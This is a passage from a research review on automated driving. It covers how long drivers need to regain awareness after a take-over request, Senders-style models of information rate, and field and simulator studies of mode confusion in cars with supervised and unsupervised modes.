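Cai, Demir and colleagues (2026), in *The Dynamics of Attention across Automated and Manual Driving Modes*, found a similar pattern among 34 simulator drivers who had no phone or other task to put away. Their car communicated through lights, sounds and messages on a tablet. The share of time the drivers spent looking through the windscreen was about 1.3 times as large in manual driving as during a take-over. During a take-over, they spent roughly nine times as large a share of their gaze on the tablet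 as in manual driving, and about three and a half times as large a share on the central mirror. Some of the attention they took off the road therefore went to checking the traffic behind, which is useful, and some went to reading the car's messages.

Pampel and colleagues tested whether a longer warning helps. Sixteen drivers travelled through a simulated motorway jam at 40 mph in an unsupervised mode, and in half of the drives they played Tetris on a tablet. They received either 5 or 50 seconds' notice of the handover. Unlike in most experiments, they could not take over early, so the researchers could separate the effect of the warning time from the effect of when drivers chose to take over. The traffic cleared just before the handover. Over the next minute, drivers averaged 60.7 mph after the short warning and 63.9 mph after the long one.

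The researchers interpret the higher speed as a sign that the long warning had prepared drivers better for the changed traffic. That is possible, but drivers may also speed up because they feel confident, whether or not they have understood the traffic. Visual search patterns did not differ significantly between the two warnings. Unexpectedly, drivers who had not been playing the game needed up to 25 seconds to settle in the lane after the short warning, whereas drivers who had been playing showed no such period. The game may have kept them alert, or the drivers without a game may have turned the wheel to try to switch the automation off, but 16 participants are too few to be sure of either explanation.

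### How awareness of the traffic builds up

None of these measures shows what a driver has understood. To study that, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway, as seen from a car in the middle lane with four or six other cars around it. Each person watched 24 clips lasting 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. After each clip, they placed the other cars on a plan of the road and marked each one as slower than, as fast as or faster than their own car. Two groups saw clips that ended in the same scene but began at different moments, so the researchers could compare viewing times without comparing different scenes.

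| What viewers had to report | Viewing time beyond which they no longer clearly improved |
|---|---|
| Sideways position of the cars | 3 s |
| Number of cars | 7 s |
| Overall positions of the cars | 12 s |
| Speeds relative to their own car | Still improving at 20 s |

Speed takes longest to judge because people infer it from changes in the scene, and they have to find the other cars before they can follow their movement. This explanation fits the viewers' glances at the mirrors, which were frequent in the first few seconds and less frequent later.

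Viewers who said they had enough time did not place the cars significantly more accurately than those who said they did not. If the same is true on the road, designers cannot rely on drivers to know when they are ready.

The figures are only a rough guide to what happens in a car. The viewers were mostly young, came from an engineering university and had nothing to do except watch. The simulated cars kept to their lanes and held their speed. A driver who has just put down a book in real traffic might need longer. But drivers don't need to know the position of every car, and can often ignore those behind.

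A follow-up study included scenes in which the car ahead slowed to a stop. Thirty-two viewers decided whether to brake, swerve left, swerve right or do nothing. Even after nine seconds, they chose correctly in only 75% of the hazardous scenes. When they had just one second, the hazard ahead kept them from scanning the rear-view mirror. Lu also cites a simulator experiment by Samuel and colleagues (2016), in which drivers needed at least eight seconds' notice to detect a possible hidden pedestrian as reliably as drivers who had been in control all along.

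These times are longer than an average take-over time of 2.7 seconds. A driver who starts steering that soon may know which lanes are occupied, but has had little time to judge how fast the cars in them are approaching. By the working group's definition, this driver has physical control but is not yet fully in the loop.

### Whether a fast response is a good one

Drivers respond quickly when they have little time to take over, but Liang and colleagues report that they also tend to overreact and perform worse. Simulator studies have often found late responses, violent manoeuvres and crashes after automated driving. Pipkorn argues that the timing of the takeover request may explain much of this. In a typical simulator experiment, the request comes when the obstacle appears. Drivers then have to reach for the wheel while the car closes in on the obstacle, whereas the manual drivers in the comparison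 group already have their hands on the wheel.

Two experiments on a test track avoided this problem by issuing the request before the hazard came into view. In the first, 17 people followed another car, which changed lanes and revealed roadworks marked with cones. They met the roadworks once while driving manually, once after 4.5 minutes of unsupervised automated driving and once after 14 minutes. The request came five to six seconds before the car ahead moved aside. Everyone resumed control, nobody hit a cone, and their driving was close to their own manual standard. The test was fairly easy because they had practised the roadworks beforehand, but four people still failed to switch off the automation at the first attempt after the longer drive.

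In the second experiment, the hazard was a surprise. After 30 minutes, the car ahead moved aside to reveal an object in the lane. One group received the request 18 seconds before they would have reached the object, and another received it 9 seconds before. Nobody crashed in either group or in a third, which had been driving with adaptive cruise control.

Both groups that received a request took about the same time to look up, hold the wheel and switch off the automation, although studies usually find that drivers take over more slowly when they have a longer time budget. Pipkorn attributes this to the design of the task. In a simulator, drivers can often wait until the obstacle becomes pressing and then brake or steer. On the test track, they had to hold down two steering-wheel buttons first, and they had only the request to respond to. Drivers with 18 seconds prepared no faster, but because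 their request came earlier, they generally began braking earlier, in some cases before the object was visible.

These results are encouraging, but they depend on a car that can predict the need for a handover well in advance and keep driving until the driver is ready. The participants were all Volvo employees, though none worked on automated driving. Pipkorn also acknowledges that the experiments could not separate the benefit of issuing the request before the hazard appears from that of giving drivers more time than most simulator studies do.

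### What changes with practice

Most experiments test people on a single day. Large, Burnett and colleagues had 49 people drive a simulated 30-minute commute on five consecutive days, with an unsupervised mode available on a dual carriageway (*A Longitudinal Simulator Study to Explore Drivers' Behaviour*). On a normal day, the car issued an alert to prepare 60 seconds before the handover and another to resume control 10 seconds before it.

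On the first day, drivers drifted left after taking over, by more than two metres on average at the worst point, and had not returned to their lane after ten seconds. They needed about eight seconds to return on the second and third days, and stayed in their lane on the last two. Some of the improvement may have come from practice with the simulator itself. No comparison group drove the route without automation, so this effect can't be measured separately.

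While their steering improved, the drivers watched the road less. During automated driving they looked at the road for about a third of the time on Monday and less than a fifth on Friday. Their trust in the car rose over the week, even though the fourth day included an emergency handover with an urgent alarm and only ten seconds' notice. They drifted least after that handover, perhaps because the alarm had made them more alert.

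Half of the drivers were told to check for hazards before they were told to take control. In the emergency, about 36% of this group checked the side mirrors. Of the drivers who were only told to take control, about 4% checked the left mirror and none checked the right. Large and colleagues found that the extra checks did not necessarily improve driving straight after the handover, although traffic was sparse and no one had to change lanes.

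Drivers without practice may need considerably longer to take over. Pipkorn describes a 2022 study by Rydström and colleagues in which drivers in congested San Francisco traffic received takeover requests without previous experience or training. They resumed control safely but took significantly longer than Pipkorn's drivers. Experiments that let people rehearse the handover may therefore underestimate how long a new owner needs the first time.

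### How much time to allow

Zhang and colleagues discuss earlier reviews that recommended a single time budget. Radlmayr and Bengler (2015) considered less than seven seconds too short for a fully distracted driver, and Walch and colleagues (2017) thought ten seconds adequate. Liang and colleagues argue that no fixed budget can suit every driver and situation. They propose that the car predict the driver's take-over time and add a buffer. If the buffer is too small, the driver is rushed, but if it is too large, the driver may treat the early request as a false alarm and ignore it. This relationship is qualitative, so designers cannot use it to calculate how many seconds to add.

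A prediction would also have to work for slow drivers. Gaspar's *Transitions of Control in Level 3 Automation* describes projects for the US road safety regulator that aim to define a "minimum sufficient transition window" from the full distribution of responses, measured over the entire transition. The result will depend on who takes part and how long the automated drives last. Participants usually know a handover is coming, and these drives are short. Pipkorn found little difference between 4.5 and 14 minutes of automation, but cites two other studies in which longer drives led to worse take-overs. An owner who is two hours into a trip and gets their first request in weeks may respond differently from these participants.

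These budgets are also for a return to manual driving. When a car changes to a supervised mode instead, researchers may have no first steering or braking input to time, but the driver still has to find the surrounding cars and judge their speeds. Lu's clips come closest to that task, and the results suggest allowing 12 to 20 seconds of watching the road in simple traffic before the driver can supervise properly.

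## How does the rate of incoming information affect the handover?

Lu's estimate of 12 to 20 seconds comes from clips in which the other cars kept their lanes and speeds. On a real road, the scene changes while the driver is still trying to understand it. The working group that defined the loop expected the speed of a driver's return to depend on how fast information about the scene changes. The idea goes back to experiments in the 1960s in which people drove with their vision blocked part of the time.

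### How long a look at the road lasts

*The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving* (Senders, Kristofferson and colleagues, 1967) assumes that drivers attend to the road only intermittently. Between looks, a driver becomes less sure of the car's position on the road and of whether another vehicle or an obstacle has appeared. When this uncertainty passes a threshold, the driver looks again. The uncertainty grows faster at higher speed and on roads with a higher information density, expressed in bits per mile.

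Senders and colleagues tested the model on an interstate highway and a racetrack, with drivers wearing a visor that blocked their view between glimpses. In some runs the researchers fixed the speed, and in others how long the visor stayed shut. Blind intervals were shorter at higher speeds. Half-second glimpses were enough for an experienced driver to keep control. They judged the model "a fair approximation of actual behavior" but left open whether it was good enough for designing cars and roads.

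Kujala, Mäkelä and colleagues (2016), in *The Attentional Demand of Automobile Driving Revisited*, restate the model in a simpler form:

D × V × t = U_max

Here D is the number of relevant events per metre of road, V is the speed, t is the time the driver goes without looking, and U_max is the most uncertainty the driver will tolerate. An event is a piece of visual information the driver uses, such as the speed of a car approaching a junction. D × V is the information rate in events per second, and doubling it halves the time a driver can go without looking. Kujala and colleagues assume that uncertainty grows in proportion to the number of events the driver expects, whereas in the original model it grew with time.

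The distance a driver covers without looking does not depend on speed, because V × t equals U_max / D. From the 1967 data, Kujala and colleagues calculated that one driver could cover about 30 metres of the interstate without looking at any of the speeds tested. That distance takes 1.8 seconds at 60 km/h, the limit of BMW's unsupervised mode, and 0.8 seconds at 130 km/h, the limit of its supervised mode.

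Kujala and colleagues then let 97 people in driving simulators choose both their speed and how long to drive blind. The distance they drove blind varied with the demands of the scene, as the model predicts, but the time varied much less. Drivers had therefore adjusted their speed to keep events coming at a rate they could tolerate.

When a driver has just looked up from an email, the car is choosing the speed, and therefore how fast new information arrives. To slow that flow, the driver has to brake or lower the set speed before they have understood the traffic.

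### How often each thing needs a look

A driver has to watch several things that change at different rates. Senders used the Nyquist-Shannon sampling theorem from signal theory to estimate how often a person needs to look at each one. To follow a signal that varies at up to W cycles per second (Hz), an observer must look at least 2W times per second. For example, the observer must look at least every two seconds if the signal varies at up to 0.25 Hz, and at least every second if it varies at up to 0.5 Hz.

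*Visual Attention in Human−Machine Interaction* (Eisma, 2021) describes how Senders tested the rule. In the first experiment, five students watched four dials whose pointers moved at different rates. The number of looks per second rose with W at a slope of 2.44, fairly close to the predicted 2. In later experiments with six dials, the slope was only 0.61. The table compares the rule with the line that Senders fitted to the six-dial results.

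| Fastest variation of the dial | Interval between looks under the 2W rule | Interval on the fitted line |
|---|---|---|
| 0.03 Hz | 16.7 s | 5.0 s |
| 0.20 Hz | 2.5 s | 3.3 s |
| 0.48 Hz | 1.0 s | 2.1 s |

People looked at the slow dials more often than the rule requires and at the fast ones less often. Senders suggested that six dials overloaded them, or that they forgot the slow dials and had to check again. They may have read a pointer's speed as well as its position, which would halve the number of looks they needed. That can't be the whole explanation, since they could have done the same with four dials.

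Eisma and two co-workers repeated the six-dial experiment with 86 university students, who pressed a key whenever a pointer crossed a mark. The results closely matched Senders's. The researchers also recorded each pointer's position when a student looked at it, which the equipment of the 1960s did not allow. The students looked at the dials at irregular intervals. They were two to three times as likely to look at a dial when its pointer was at the mark as when it was 45 degrees away, and a fast-moving pointer drew their eyes even on a dial that was usually slow. The average rate of change therefore explains only part of where people look.

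A further objection is that people look where they expect to find something of value. Eisma uses a model by the psychologist Christopher Wickens that predicts where people look from how much something stands out, how much effort it takes to look at it, how often it changes and how much it matters. The last two are hard to separate outside the laboratory. In an early study of 40 pilots landing aircraft, the researchers treated frequent looks at an instrument as a sign of its importance, but the pilots may have looked at those instruments because their pointers moved fastest. Senders's experiments could not test value either, because his dials were all equally important.

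How often something on the road changes doesn't show how much it matters to the driver. A flickering advertisement changes quickly but gives the driver no useful information, while the brake lights of the car ahead may stay off for ten minutes and then matter a great deal. Kujala and colleagues partly avoid this problem by counting only events that are relevant to driving. But researchers then have to decide what is relevant before they can measure the information rate, so two teams could get different rates for the same road.

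### Starting without a picture of the scene

These models describe people who already have a picture of the scene and are keeping it up to date. A driver who has been answering email passed any reasonable threshold long ago. The models predict that this driver will look at the road if they are trying to follow it, but not how many looks they will need to catch up.

The sampling rule can give a rough estimate of how many cars a driver can track. Suppose each look takes half a second and updates the driver on one car, and each car's movement varies at up to 0.25 Hz. The driver then has to look at each car every two seconds, which leaves time for four cars. With six cars around, as in some of the clips Lu, Coster and de Winter used, the first look is out of date before the driver has checked them all. If the movements vary at up to 0.5 Hz, the driver can track only two cars.

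A fast-changing scene is harder to take in because the driver has to look more often and each observation goes out of date sooner. In slow traffic, drivers can add each observation to the earlier ones until they have a complete picture, but when traffic changes quickly, many of their looks go into replacing what they learned a few seconds before.

This calculation probably underestimates how many cars a driver can monitor, because one look can take in several. It may also underestimate how long each look needs to be. Half a second was enough for an experienced driver to keep control on roads that Senders and colleagues had chosen, but judging how fast another car is approaching may take longer.

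The dial experiment gives some support to the idea that a busy road draws the driver's attention back sooner, since movement attracted the students' eyes, probably through peripheral vision. However, they responded in time to only about half of the crossings. They did worst on the slowest dial, where they caught 31%, compared with at least 47% on each of the others. If drivers behave in the same way, fast traffic in the next lane could attract a returning driver's attention while they miss a lorry ahead that is gradually slowing down. Unlike a returning driver, though, the students had been watching throughout and had nothing to catch up on.

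People also adjusted their looking much less to how fast each dial was moving when the fastest dials were at the outer edges of the display. The slope relating looks to rate of change was 0.44 in that arrangement, compared with 1.00 when the fastest dials were in the middle. In a car, traffic coming up from behind appears in the mirrors, which are towards the edges of the driver's view. A returning driver may therefore neglect some of the fastest-changing information on the road because it takes more effort to look at.

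### Traffic density and the difficulty of the situation

Senders and colleagues varied the information rate by changing the speed on a given road, and the dial experiments varied it by changing how fast the pointers moved. None of those experiments included a handover. Take-over experiments do, but they have mostly varied traffic density or the type of hazard rather than the information rate itself.

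The rate of incoming information depends on relative speed as well as traffic density. If the next lane has thirty vehicles per kilometre, there is one about every 33 metres. A driver travelling 10 metres per second faster than that lane passes a vehicle every 3.3 seconds, while a driver moving at the same speed passes none. A traffic jam is very dense but may change slowly. When it clears, density falls but speeds rise, so the information rate may rise or fall.

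*How Traffic Situations and Non-Driving Related Tasks Affect the Take-Over Quality* reports a 2014 simulator experiment by Radlmayr, Gold and colleagues. They kept the time budget constant and varied the traffic and whether drivers did a visual task or a memory task before the request to take over. With about 30 vehicles per kilometre in the neighbouring lane, drivers took longer to take over than with no traffic, and their manoeuvres produced higher accelerations.

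Gold, Körber and colleagues (2016), in *Taking over Control from Highly Automated Vehicles in Complex Traffic Situations*, compared the effect of traffic with that of a spoken game of twenty questions. Traffic led to longer take-over times, shorter times to collision and more collisions. The game did not affect take-over time.

These findings are consistent with an effect of information rate, but traffic in the next lane also limits the driver's options. On an empty road, a driver can steer around a stopped car without much thought. If the next lane is occupied, they have to find a gap or brake, and choosing between the two takes time even if every car in that lane holds a constant speed. The experiments can't separate the time drivers spent taking in the scene from the time they spent deciding what to do.

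Denser traffic also makes supervision more demanding when no handover takes place. Stanton and Young found in 2005 that people driving with adaptive cruise control had a higher workload at about 15 and 23 vehicles per kilometre than at about 7. These drivers still steered, so the result may not fully apply to a Level 2 mode.

*Adaptive Bounded-Rationality Modeling of Early-Stage Takeover in Shared-Control Driving* (2026) describes an experiment that comes closer to varying a rate. The researchers set the traffic density around simulated roadworks by time headway, the number of seconds between one vehicle and the next. But headway describes the flow of traffic past a fixed point on the road, and the rate at which a driver receives information also depends on their speed relative to that traffic.

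### The situation compared with the driver's state

If the situation determines how hard a handover is, the driver's state beforehand may matter less than carmakers and researchers often assume. Radlmayr's (2020) doctoral dissertation, *Take-over Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving*, compared the two in driving simulators. One experiment examined how drivers changed during long periods of automation, and another examined the effects of different activities. In both, the situation strongly affected the take-over, but the changes in driver state did not. The activities in the second experiment significantly changed the drivers' state without measurably affecting how they took over.

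Radlmayr then pooled the data and fitted statistical models that allowed for differences between drivers. The situation again had strong effects, while traffic density, age and visual attention influenced some of the measures. Drivers differed greatly in how soon they took over and how they braked, but hardly at all in time to collision or sideways acceleration. A driver who usually responds late may therefore have much the same safety margin as one who responds early.

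Azimi, Hakiminejad and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Dominates*, reached a similar conclusion. In a simulator, 38 drivers each faced two hazards under three conditions. In one hazard, a pedestrian stepped into the road unexpectedly, kept moving and then stopped there. In the other, a stopped or crashed vehicle blocked the left lane. The three conditions differed in what drivers did before the take-over request. They either had no task, held a conversation or did a memory task that involved tracking what they had heard two items earlier.

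| Measure, with no task beforehand | Pedestrian | Crashed vehicle |
|---|---|---|
| Time from first control input to clearing the hazard | 15.1 s | 8.6 s |
| Average deceleration while slowing | 3.3 m/s² | 2.1 m/s² |
| Separate braking events | 1.1 | 0.6 |

These are estimates from the researchers' statistical model. The conversation and the memory task made no significant difference to any of the three measures.

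The longer time for the pedestrian is consistent with a changing scene being harder to deal with, since the driver had to follow someone who was moving. But the hazards also differed in urgency, predictability and position on the road. Timing started at the first steering, braking or accelerator input, so the times measure how long the manoeuvre took, not how long drivers needed to respond to the request. Part of the difference may come from the manoeuvre that each hazard required. The simulator recorded the car's movements only once a second, which is adequate for a difference of 6.5 seconds but makes the count of braking events less reliable.

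Neither task required drivers to look away from the road, so the experiment does not represent a driver reading email. Drivers reported less mental demand, effort and frustration with the memory task than with no task, although Azimi and colleagues had predicted that it would increase workload. The task may have kept them alert, as Tetris may have done for drivers in Pampel and colleagues' study, or the take-over may have seemed easy compared with the memory task.

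Evidence also suggests that driver state matters. In their much larger collection of experiments, Zhang and colleagues found that people took longer to take over when they were holding a device or doing a visual task. The AAA Foundation's *Measuring and Predicting Drivers’ Takeover Readiness and Supporting Takeover Transitions* (2023), from a US road-safety research organisation, describes a study in which 32 drivers played Tetris in a simulated Level 3 car. The researchers used measurements from before each take-over to predict how well drivers would perform. Skin conductance, which changes with arousal, was the most useful measure, and predictions were best with data from the last 11 seconds.

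The two sets of findings are compatible because a measure can help to rank drivers who face the same situation even if changing the situation would affect all of them far more. A car that monitors its driver but not the traffic will still misestimate how much time the driver needs.

None of this work isolates how information rate affects a returning driver. An experiment that did so would have to keep the number and positions of the cars the same, vary how fast they move relative to one another, and give the driver the same safe options each time. It would also have to test what the driver had understood, as Lu did with clips.

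### The car's messages

At a handover, the driver must take in information from the car as well as from the road. The spoken request in Azimi and colleagues' experiment was 15 words long, which takes about six seconds to say at an ordinary pace. A driver can listen while watching the road, but reading a message takes time away from watching it, as the tablet did in Cai and colleagues' experiment.

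More information could still help if it saves the driver from searching the scene for the reason behind the request. Radlmayr tested this with a head-up display, which projects information into the driver's view of the road. The display showed why the driver had to take over and where the automation would reach its limit. Drivers found it more usable and satisfying than a generic display and rated the take-over as safer, but they performed no better. Such information may make a handover more comfortable without making it safer, so drivers' ratings could mislead a designer who relies on them.

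Another of Radlmayr's experiments gave drivers a way to monitor the traffic in their peripheral vision while they were busy with something else, but this did not significantly improve their take-overs either. In the *Adaptive Bounded-Rationality* experiment, some drivers received only a general instruction to take over, and others also received information about the risk ahead.

The car can also direct the driver's eyes to a particular place. In a second study described by the AAA Foundation, 12 drivers took over in a simulator while another vehicle was about to enter their blind spot. For four seconds, a red box around the side mirror either flashed five times a second or stayed steady. In a control condition there was no box. Drivers with the flashing box were less likely to collide with a secondary hazard during the take-over.

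The flashing box changes much faster than anything else the driver has to watch, and following every flash would take ten looks a second under the sampling rule. But the box conveys only one fact, so the driver just needs to notice it once and check the mirror. The rate at which a display changes is therefore a poor measure of how much it demands of the driver. The box also makes something important stand out in a place where people tend to look too little. This may be why it helped and Radlmayr's explanations did not, although a test on 12 drivers with an average age of 26 can't show how well it would work for drivers in general.

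*Improving Take-over Situation by Active Communication* (2021) proposes a car that would pick out the relevant parts of the scene, including objects hidden from the driver, direct the driver's gaze to them and suggest what to do. For example, if there were an obstacle 100 metres ahead and dense traffic in the lanes on either side, the driver would need to slow down and stop. This could reduce how often the driver needs to look around, because the car would already have done much of the searching.

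The proposal depends on the car's sensors and maps, and possibly on data from other vehicles. The software in a simulator has the position of every vehicle, but a real car may issue a take-over request because a sensor is dirty or because it can't interpret what is ahead. The guidance could then leave out the hazard the driver needs to see, and a driver who had learned to rely on it might not look for the hazard unprompted.

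## Do drivers know which mode the car is in?

A driver who has caught up on what the surrounding traffic is doing also has to know whether the car is steering and whether it needs supervision. Otherwise they may do something that would be right in another mode but is dangerous in the current one. Researchers call this a mode error and studied it before cars had automated modes.

### Mode errors in text editors and cockpits

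Plum and Shi (2025), in *Raising Awareness for Confusion*, trace some of the early research to text editors, in which one key could do different things depending on the mode. Aviation Today's *Reducing Mode Errors Through Design* (2005) gives the more familiar example of a universal remote control. Someone presses the power button to switch on the DVD player but switches off the television, because the remote was still in television mode. Some people, including pilots, got so tired of this that they went back to a separate remote for each device.

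The person pressed the correct button, and the remote worked as designed. According to *Mode Error in Supervisory Control*, a chapter of *Behind Human Error*, a mode error requires both a user who has lost track of the mode and a device that responds differently to the same input in different modes.

An aircraft's autopilot can change mode by itself when conditions change, and the pilot may still think it is managing the altitude after it has stopped. Sarter and Woods (1993) studied how pilots work with flight management systems, and their report for NASA includes a paper titled "How in the world did I ever get into that mode?" A car can also change mode by itself, for example when heavy rain switches off its supervised mode.

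### Three failures that look alike

If a driver reads a text message while the car is in a supervised mode, an observer could not tell by watching which of three possible explanations is correct.

| Failure | Knows which mode is active? | Knows what it requires? | What the driver is thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong about the mode | No | Not for the mode that is active | "The unsupervised mode is on, so I can read." |
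| Wrong about the rules | Yes | No | "The supervised mode is on, and it lets me read." |
| Disregards the rules | Yes | Yes | "I should be watching the road, but this is urgent." |

Andrew Monk, who studied mode errors in computing, similarly distinguished in 1986 between knowing what modes a device has and what they do, and knowing which one is active. A driver needs both to have mode awareness.

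A driver who knowingly breaks the rules is not confused, and psychologists usually call this misuse. Kim, Novakazi and Karlsson (2025), in *Is conditionally automated driving a bad idea?*, nevertheless use "mode confusion" for all three failures. Grouping them under one term makes it harder to decide what to do about each. A clearer display might help a driver who is wrong about the mode, but it will do little for one who has decided to answer the message anyway.

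### Adding a second automated mode

Feldhütter and colleagues (2018), as described by Kim and colleagues, examined whether a second automated mode makes confusion more likely. The car had only a supervised mode in one part of the study and alternated between supervised and unsupervised modes in the other. Drivers lost mode awareness and made more mode errors when the modes alternated.

Both parts included supervised driving, so the difficulty of supervising cannot fully explain the difference. Drivers may have forgotten which mode was on, or they may have got used to looking away in the unsupervised mode and kept doing it in the supervised one. *Perception's Role for Mental Model Formation in Automated Driving* (Novakazi, 2025) reports that a 2019 simulator study by Feldhütter and colleagues found confusion between two modes to be a particular problem during transitions. It also cites a 2018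 survey in which people could tell driver assistance from full automation but had difficulty distinguishing the levels in between.

Drivers can also lose track of the mode when the car has only supervised automation. Wilson and colleagues (2020) observed people driving a Tesla Model S on the road. Van der Ploeg, Subraveti and colleagues (2025) recount in *Application of SOTIF for the assessment of HMIs* that some drivers thought the car was steering and controlling its speed when it was controlling only its speed, or neither. They often learned of the mistake from the researchers or the car's behaviour rather than from its display. One man noticed he was having to steer to stay in the lane, and only then saw that the large blue automation symbol was missing from the dashboard.

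Kim and colleagues report that drivers in that study missed an unintended deactivation even though the car gave both a sound and a visual cue. Some only realised the automation was off when the car failed to slow down. Drivers would not get even that late cue if the car changed from an unsupervised to a supervised mode.

### Sixteen drivers in Gothenburg

Kim and colleagues studied a car with manual, supervised and unsupervised modes on a public highway in Gothenburg, Sweden, in September 2022. The 16 drivers had an average age of 44, commuted by car every day and were used to adaptive cruise control. None worked in the car industry.

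The participants drove a modified Volvo XC90. Its supervised mode was a working system that they started with a button, and they had to keep their hands on the wheel while using it. The unsupervised mode was a Wizard-of-Oz simulation. They could start it by holding down two buttons, but only after the car announced that the mode was available.

Before the drive, the researchers explained both modes, much as a dealer might to someone collecting a new car. The participants then drove for about 45 minutes at up to 80 km/h, saying what they were thinking. The unsupervised mode was available four times in each direction, for one to three minutes at a time. Each stretch ended with a take-over request and a return to manual driving. Halfway through, the researchers switched to a different display, and the order of the two displays varied between participants. After the drive, they interviewed each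 participant for about half an hour.

| What the researchers observed | Cases | With display A | With display B | Drivers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switched off the supervised mode by accident | 6 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Tried to start the unsupervised mode where it was unavailable | 19 | 16 | 3 | 4 or 15 |
| Took hands off the wheel in the supervised mode | 11 | 4 | 7 | 5 |
| Kept hands on the wheel in the unsupervised mode | 12 | 7 | 5 | 3 |
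| Unsure of the mode after a take-over request | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

The number of drivers who tried to start the unsupervised mode too early is uncertain because it appears as four in the paper's text and as 15 in its table. Four is more plausible, since a second paper on these drives attributes all errors of this kind to five people.

Some drivers accidentally switched off the supervised mode by pressing the brake or holding down the accelerator. They eventually noticed the change on the display but did not know the cause. One guessed, "Maybe I am pressing something that it does not want me to." The car also gave no reason when the unsupervised mode would not start, so drivers kept trying.

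Three drivers were unsure which mode the car was in after a take-over request, but only at the first request. Two of them expected the car to return to the supervised mode they had been using before. Most respondents to the earlier online survey expected manual driving instead, but the survey described each mode separately, whereas these drivers had an earlier mode to return to.

If every planned request took place, the 16 drivers received 128 requests and expressed confusion after about 2% of them. The true rate of confusion could be higher, because a driver who is confident about the wrong mode has no reason to mention it.

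The differences between the displays are hard to interpret. Display A showed a large picture of a hand on the wheel, while display B had a small icon. Kim and colleagues suggest that this is why drivers let go of the wheel more often with display B, but they attribute the much larger difference in attempts to start the unsupervised mode, 16 against 3, to trial and error. A few drivers repeating the same mistake could produce either difference.

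*Mind Over Matter* (Novakazi, Kim and Karlsson, 2025) almost certainly describes the same drives. The month, city, car and number of drivers match, as do the average and spread of the drivers' ages. Both papers quote some of the same remarks, and *Mind Over Matter* says it builds directly on the earlier paper. It is therefore another analysis of the same 16 people, not independent evidence.

The second analysis counts 64 errors, while the categories in the first add up to 51, which shows how much the totals depend on the researchers' definitions. The second analysis classifies 25 of its errors, made by eight drivers, as mode confusion, and attributes 24 of those to drivers misunderstanding what the two automated modes were for. One driver said, "I consider myself responsible 100% of the time," even though the unsupervised mode allowed drivers to stop watching the road.

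Another 37 errors were actions the situation did not call for, such as trying to start the unsupervised mode in the wrong place. Novakazi and colleagues link most of these to what drivers had read about automated cars, their experience with their own cars, or too much trust. In two further cases, drivers responded to a take-over request by moving their hands on the wheel instead of pressing the buttons. They took the request as a warning about how they were holding the wheel, which would make sense in a supervised mode.

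Novakazi and colleagues conclude that a better display cannot solve the problem alone, because the main types of error occurred with both displays. They counted 15 cases of mode confusion with display B, which they had designed to be clearer, and 10 with display A. Their redesign did not eliminate confusion, but this does not show that preconceptions matter more than displays in general, since the study compared only two displays and did not try to change what drivers believed beforehand.

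### Why drivers let go of the wheel

Five of the Gothenburg drivers took their hands off the wheel in the supervised mode, but this does not mean that five drivers thought the unsupervised mode was on. Kim and colleagues consider several other explanations:

- **They had misunderstood the instructions.** These drivers may have known that the supervised mode was on but thought that it allowed them to let go.
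- **They were testing the car.** In two of the 11 cases, the driver's hands hovered close to the wheel, as if to find out what the car would do.
- **They had come to trust the car.** After a few minutes in the unsupervised mode, drivers may have felt safe without holding the wheel and kept up the habit after the mode changed.

The drivers' comments sometimes help to distinguish deliberate tests from confusion. One driver let go of the wheel and remarked that the car was not telling them to hold on, which could indicate both a test and real uncertainty about the rules. Novakazi and colleagues did not count an action as an error if the driver's comments showed that it was a deliberate experiment. This rule is sensible, but it depends on drivers explaining their actions, which people often don't do.

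The three drivers who kept their hands on the wheel in the unsupervised mode are even harder to classify, because holding the wheel was allowed. They may have been confused, or they may have distrusted a car they had used for less than an hour. Two of them held the wheel throughout every unsupervised stretch. One said they were trying to work out the difference between the two systems, which is better evidence of confusion than holding the wheel.

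The researchers sat in the car throughout, which may have affected the results. Kim and colleagues think this may have discouraged drivers from experimenting. It may also have made some drivers feel safe enough to let go.

### How to measure what a driver knows

There is no standard test of mode awareness. Many studies infer it from behaviour, counting drivers as aware if they do what the mode requires and as confused if they don't. Plum and Shi object that drivers can act correctly by chance or because the display prompts them, and can act incorrectly while knowing which mode is on.

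Suppose that 10 out of 100 drivers in a supervised mode think the unsupervised mode is on, and that all 10 let go of the wheel. If 9 of the other 90 also let go, for convenience or to test the car, a study that treats letting go as a sign of confusion would count 19 confused drivers, almost double the true number.

Kurpiers and colleagues (2020) proposed a method that measures knowledge and behaviour separately. A five-part questionnaire tests what the driver understands about the modes, and the researchers also record the driver's gaze and driving. If a driver answers correctly but looks away in a supervised mode, they may have lost track of the active mode or may be disregarding its rules. If they answer incorrectly, they probably did not understand the modes before the drive began. The method is time-consuming, so it is hard to use with many people.

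Researchers who want to know whether a driver has lost track of the active mode need to ask at the moment it matters. In *Who is driving?* (2025), De Goede, Cleij and colleagues at SWOV, the Dutch institute for road safety research, set out to develop a way to do this for the Dutch infrastructure ministry, using a virtual-reality driving simulator. Van der Ploeg and colleagues describe searching the manuals and owners' forums of two cars on the market for things that might confuse drivers, and building these into simulated displays. They then paused the drive and asked participants which mode they thought was on.

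Pausing to ask drivers which mode the car is in has given promising results, and it can distinguish a driver who is wrong about the mode from one who is ignoring it. But the pause interrupts the drive, and a driver who expects questions about the mode may check the display more often than usual. Hogema, van Weperen and colleagues (2025) tested a questionnaire in a driving simulator to see whether it can distinguish poor, intermediate and good displays.

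### Testing a BMW on the road

Van der Ploeg and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, looked for sources of confusion in a car that people can buy, the BMW 740d. They adapted a safety standard that covers hazards arising even when nothing has broken. They read the car's manual and drew a diagram of its modes, from no assistance to an unsupervised mode for traffic jams. For each message between car and driver, they asked whether the recipient might miss it, fail to interpret it or misinterpret it. They then drove the car on roads around Düsseldorf, concentrating on two of the transitions between modes.

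One of these was the change from a supervised mode in which drivers must hold the wheel to one in which they may let go. Based on the manual, the researchers expected the car to make this change by itself. On the road, the display showed when the hands-free mode was ready, but the driver had to release the wheel to start it. Letting go is a mistake when that mode isn't ready, so a driver has to check the display first.

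The other transition was from the unsupervised mode to manual driving. Once, the slow traffic sped up a few seconds after a driver started the unsupervised mode, and the car issued a take-over request. He saw the gap ahead growing and pressed the accelerator to the floor, but touched the wheel only lightly. The car did not respond until he gripped the wheel firmly.

Van der Ploeg and colleagues note that the car was following a UN rule, under which pressing the accelerator can end this mode only if the driver is holding the wheel. The driver knew he had to take over, but not which actions the car would accept as taking over. When there was no urgent need to accelerate or brake, other test drivers avoided this problem because they took hold of the wheel first.

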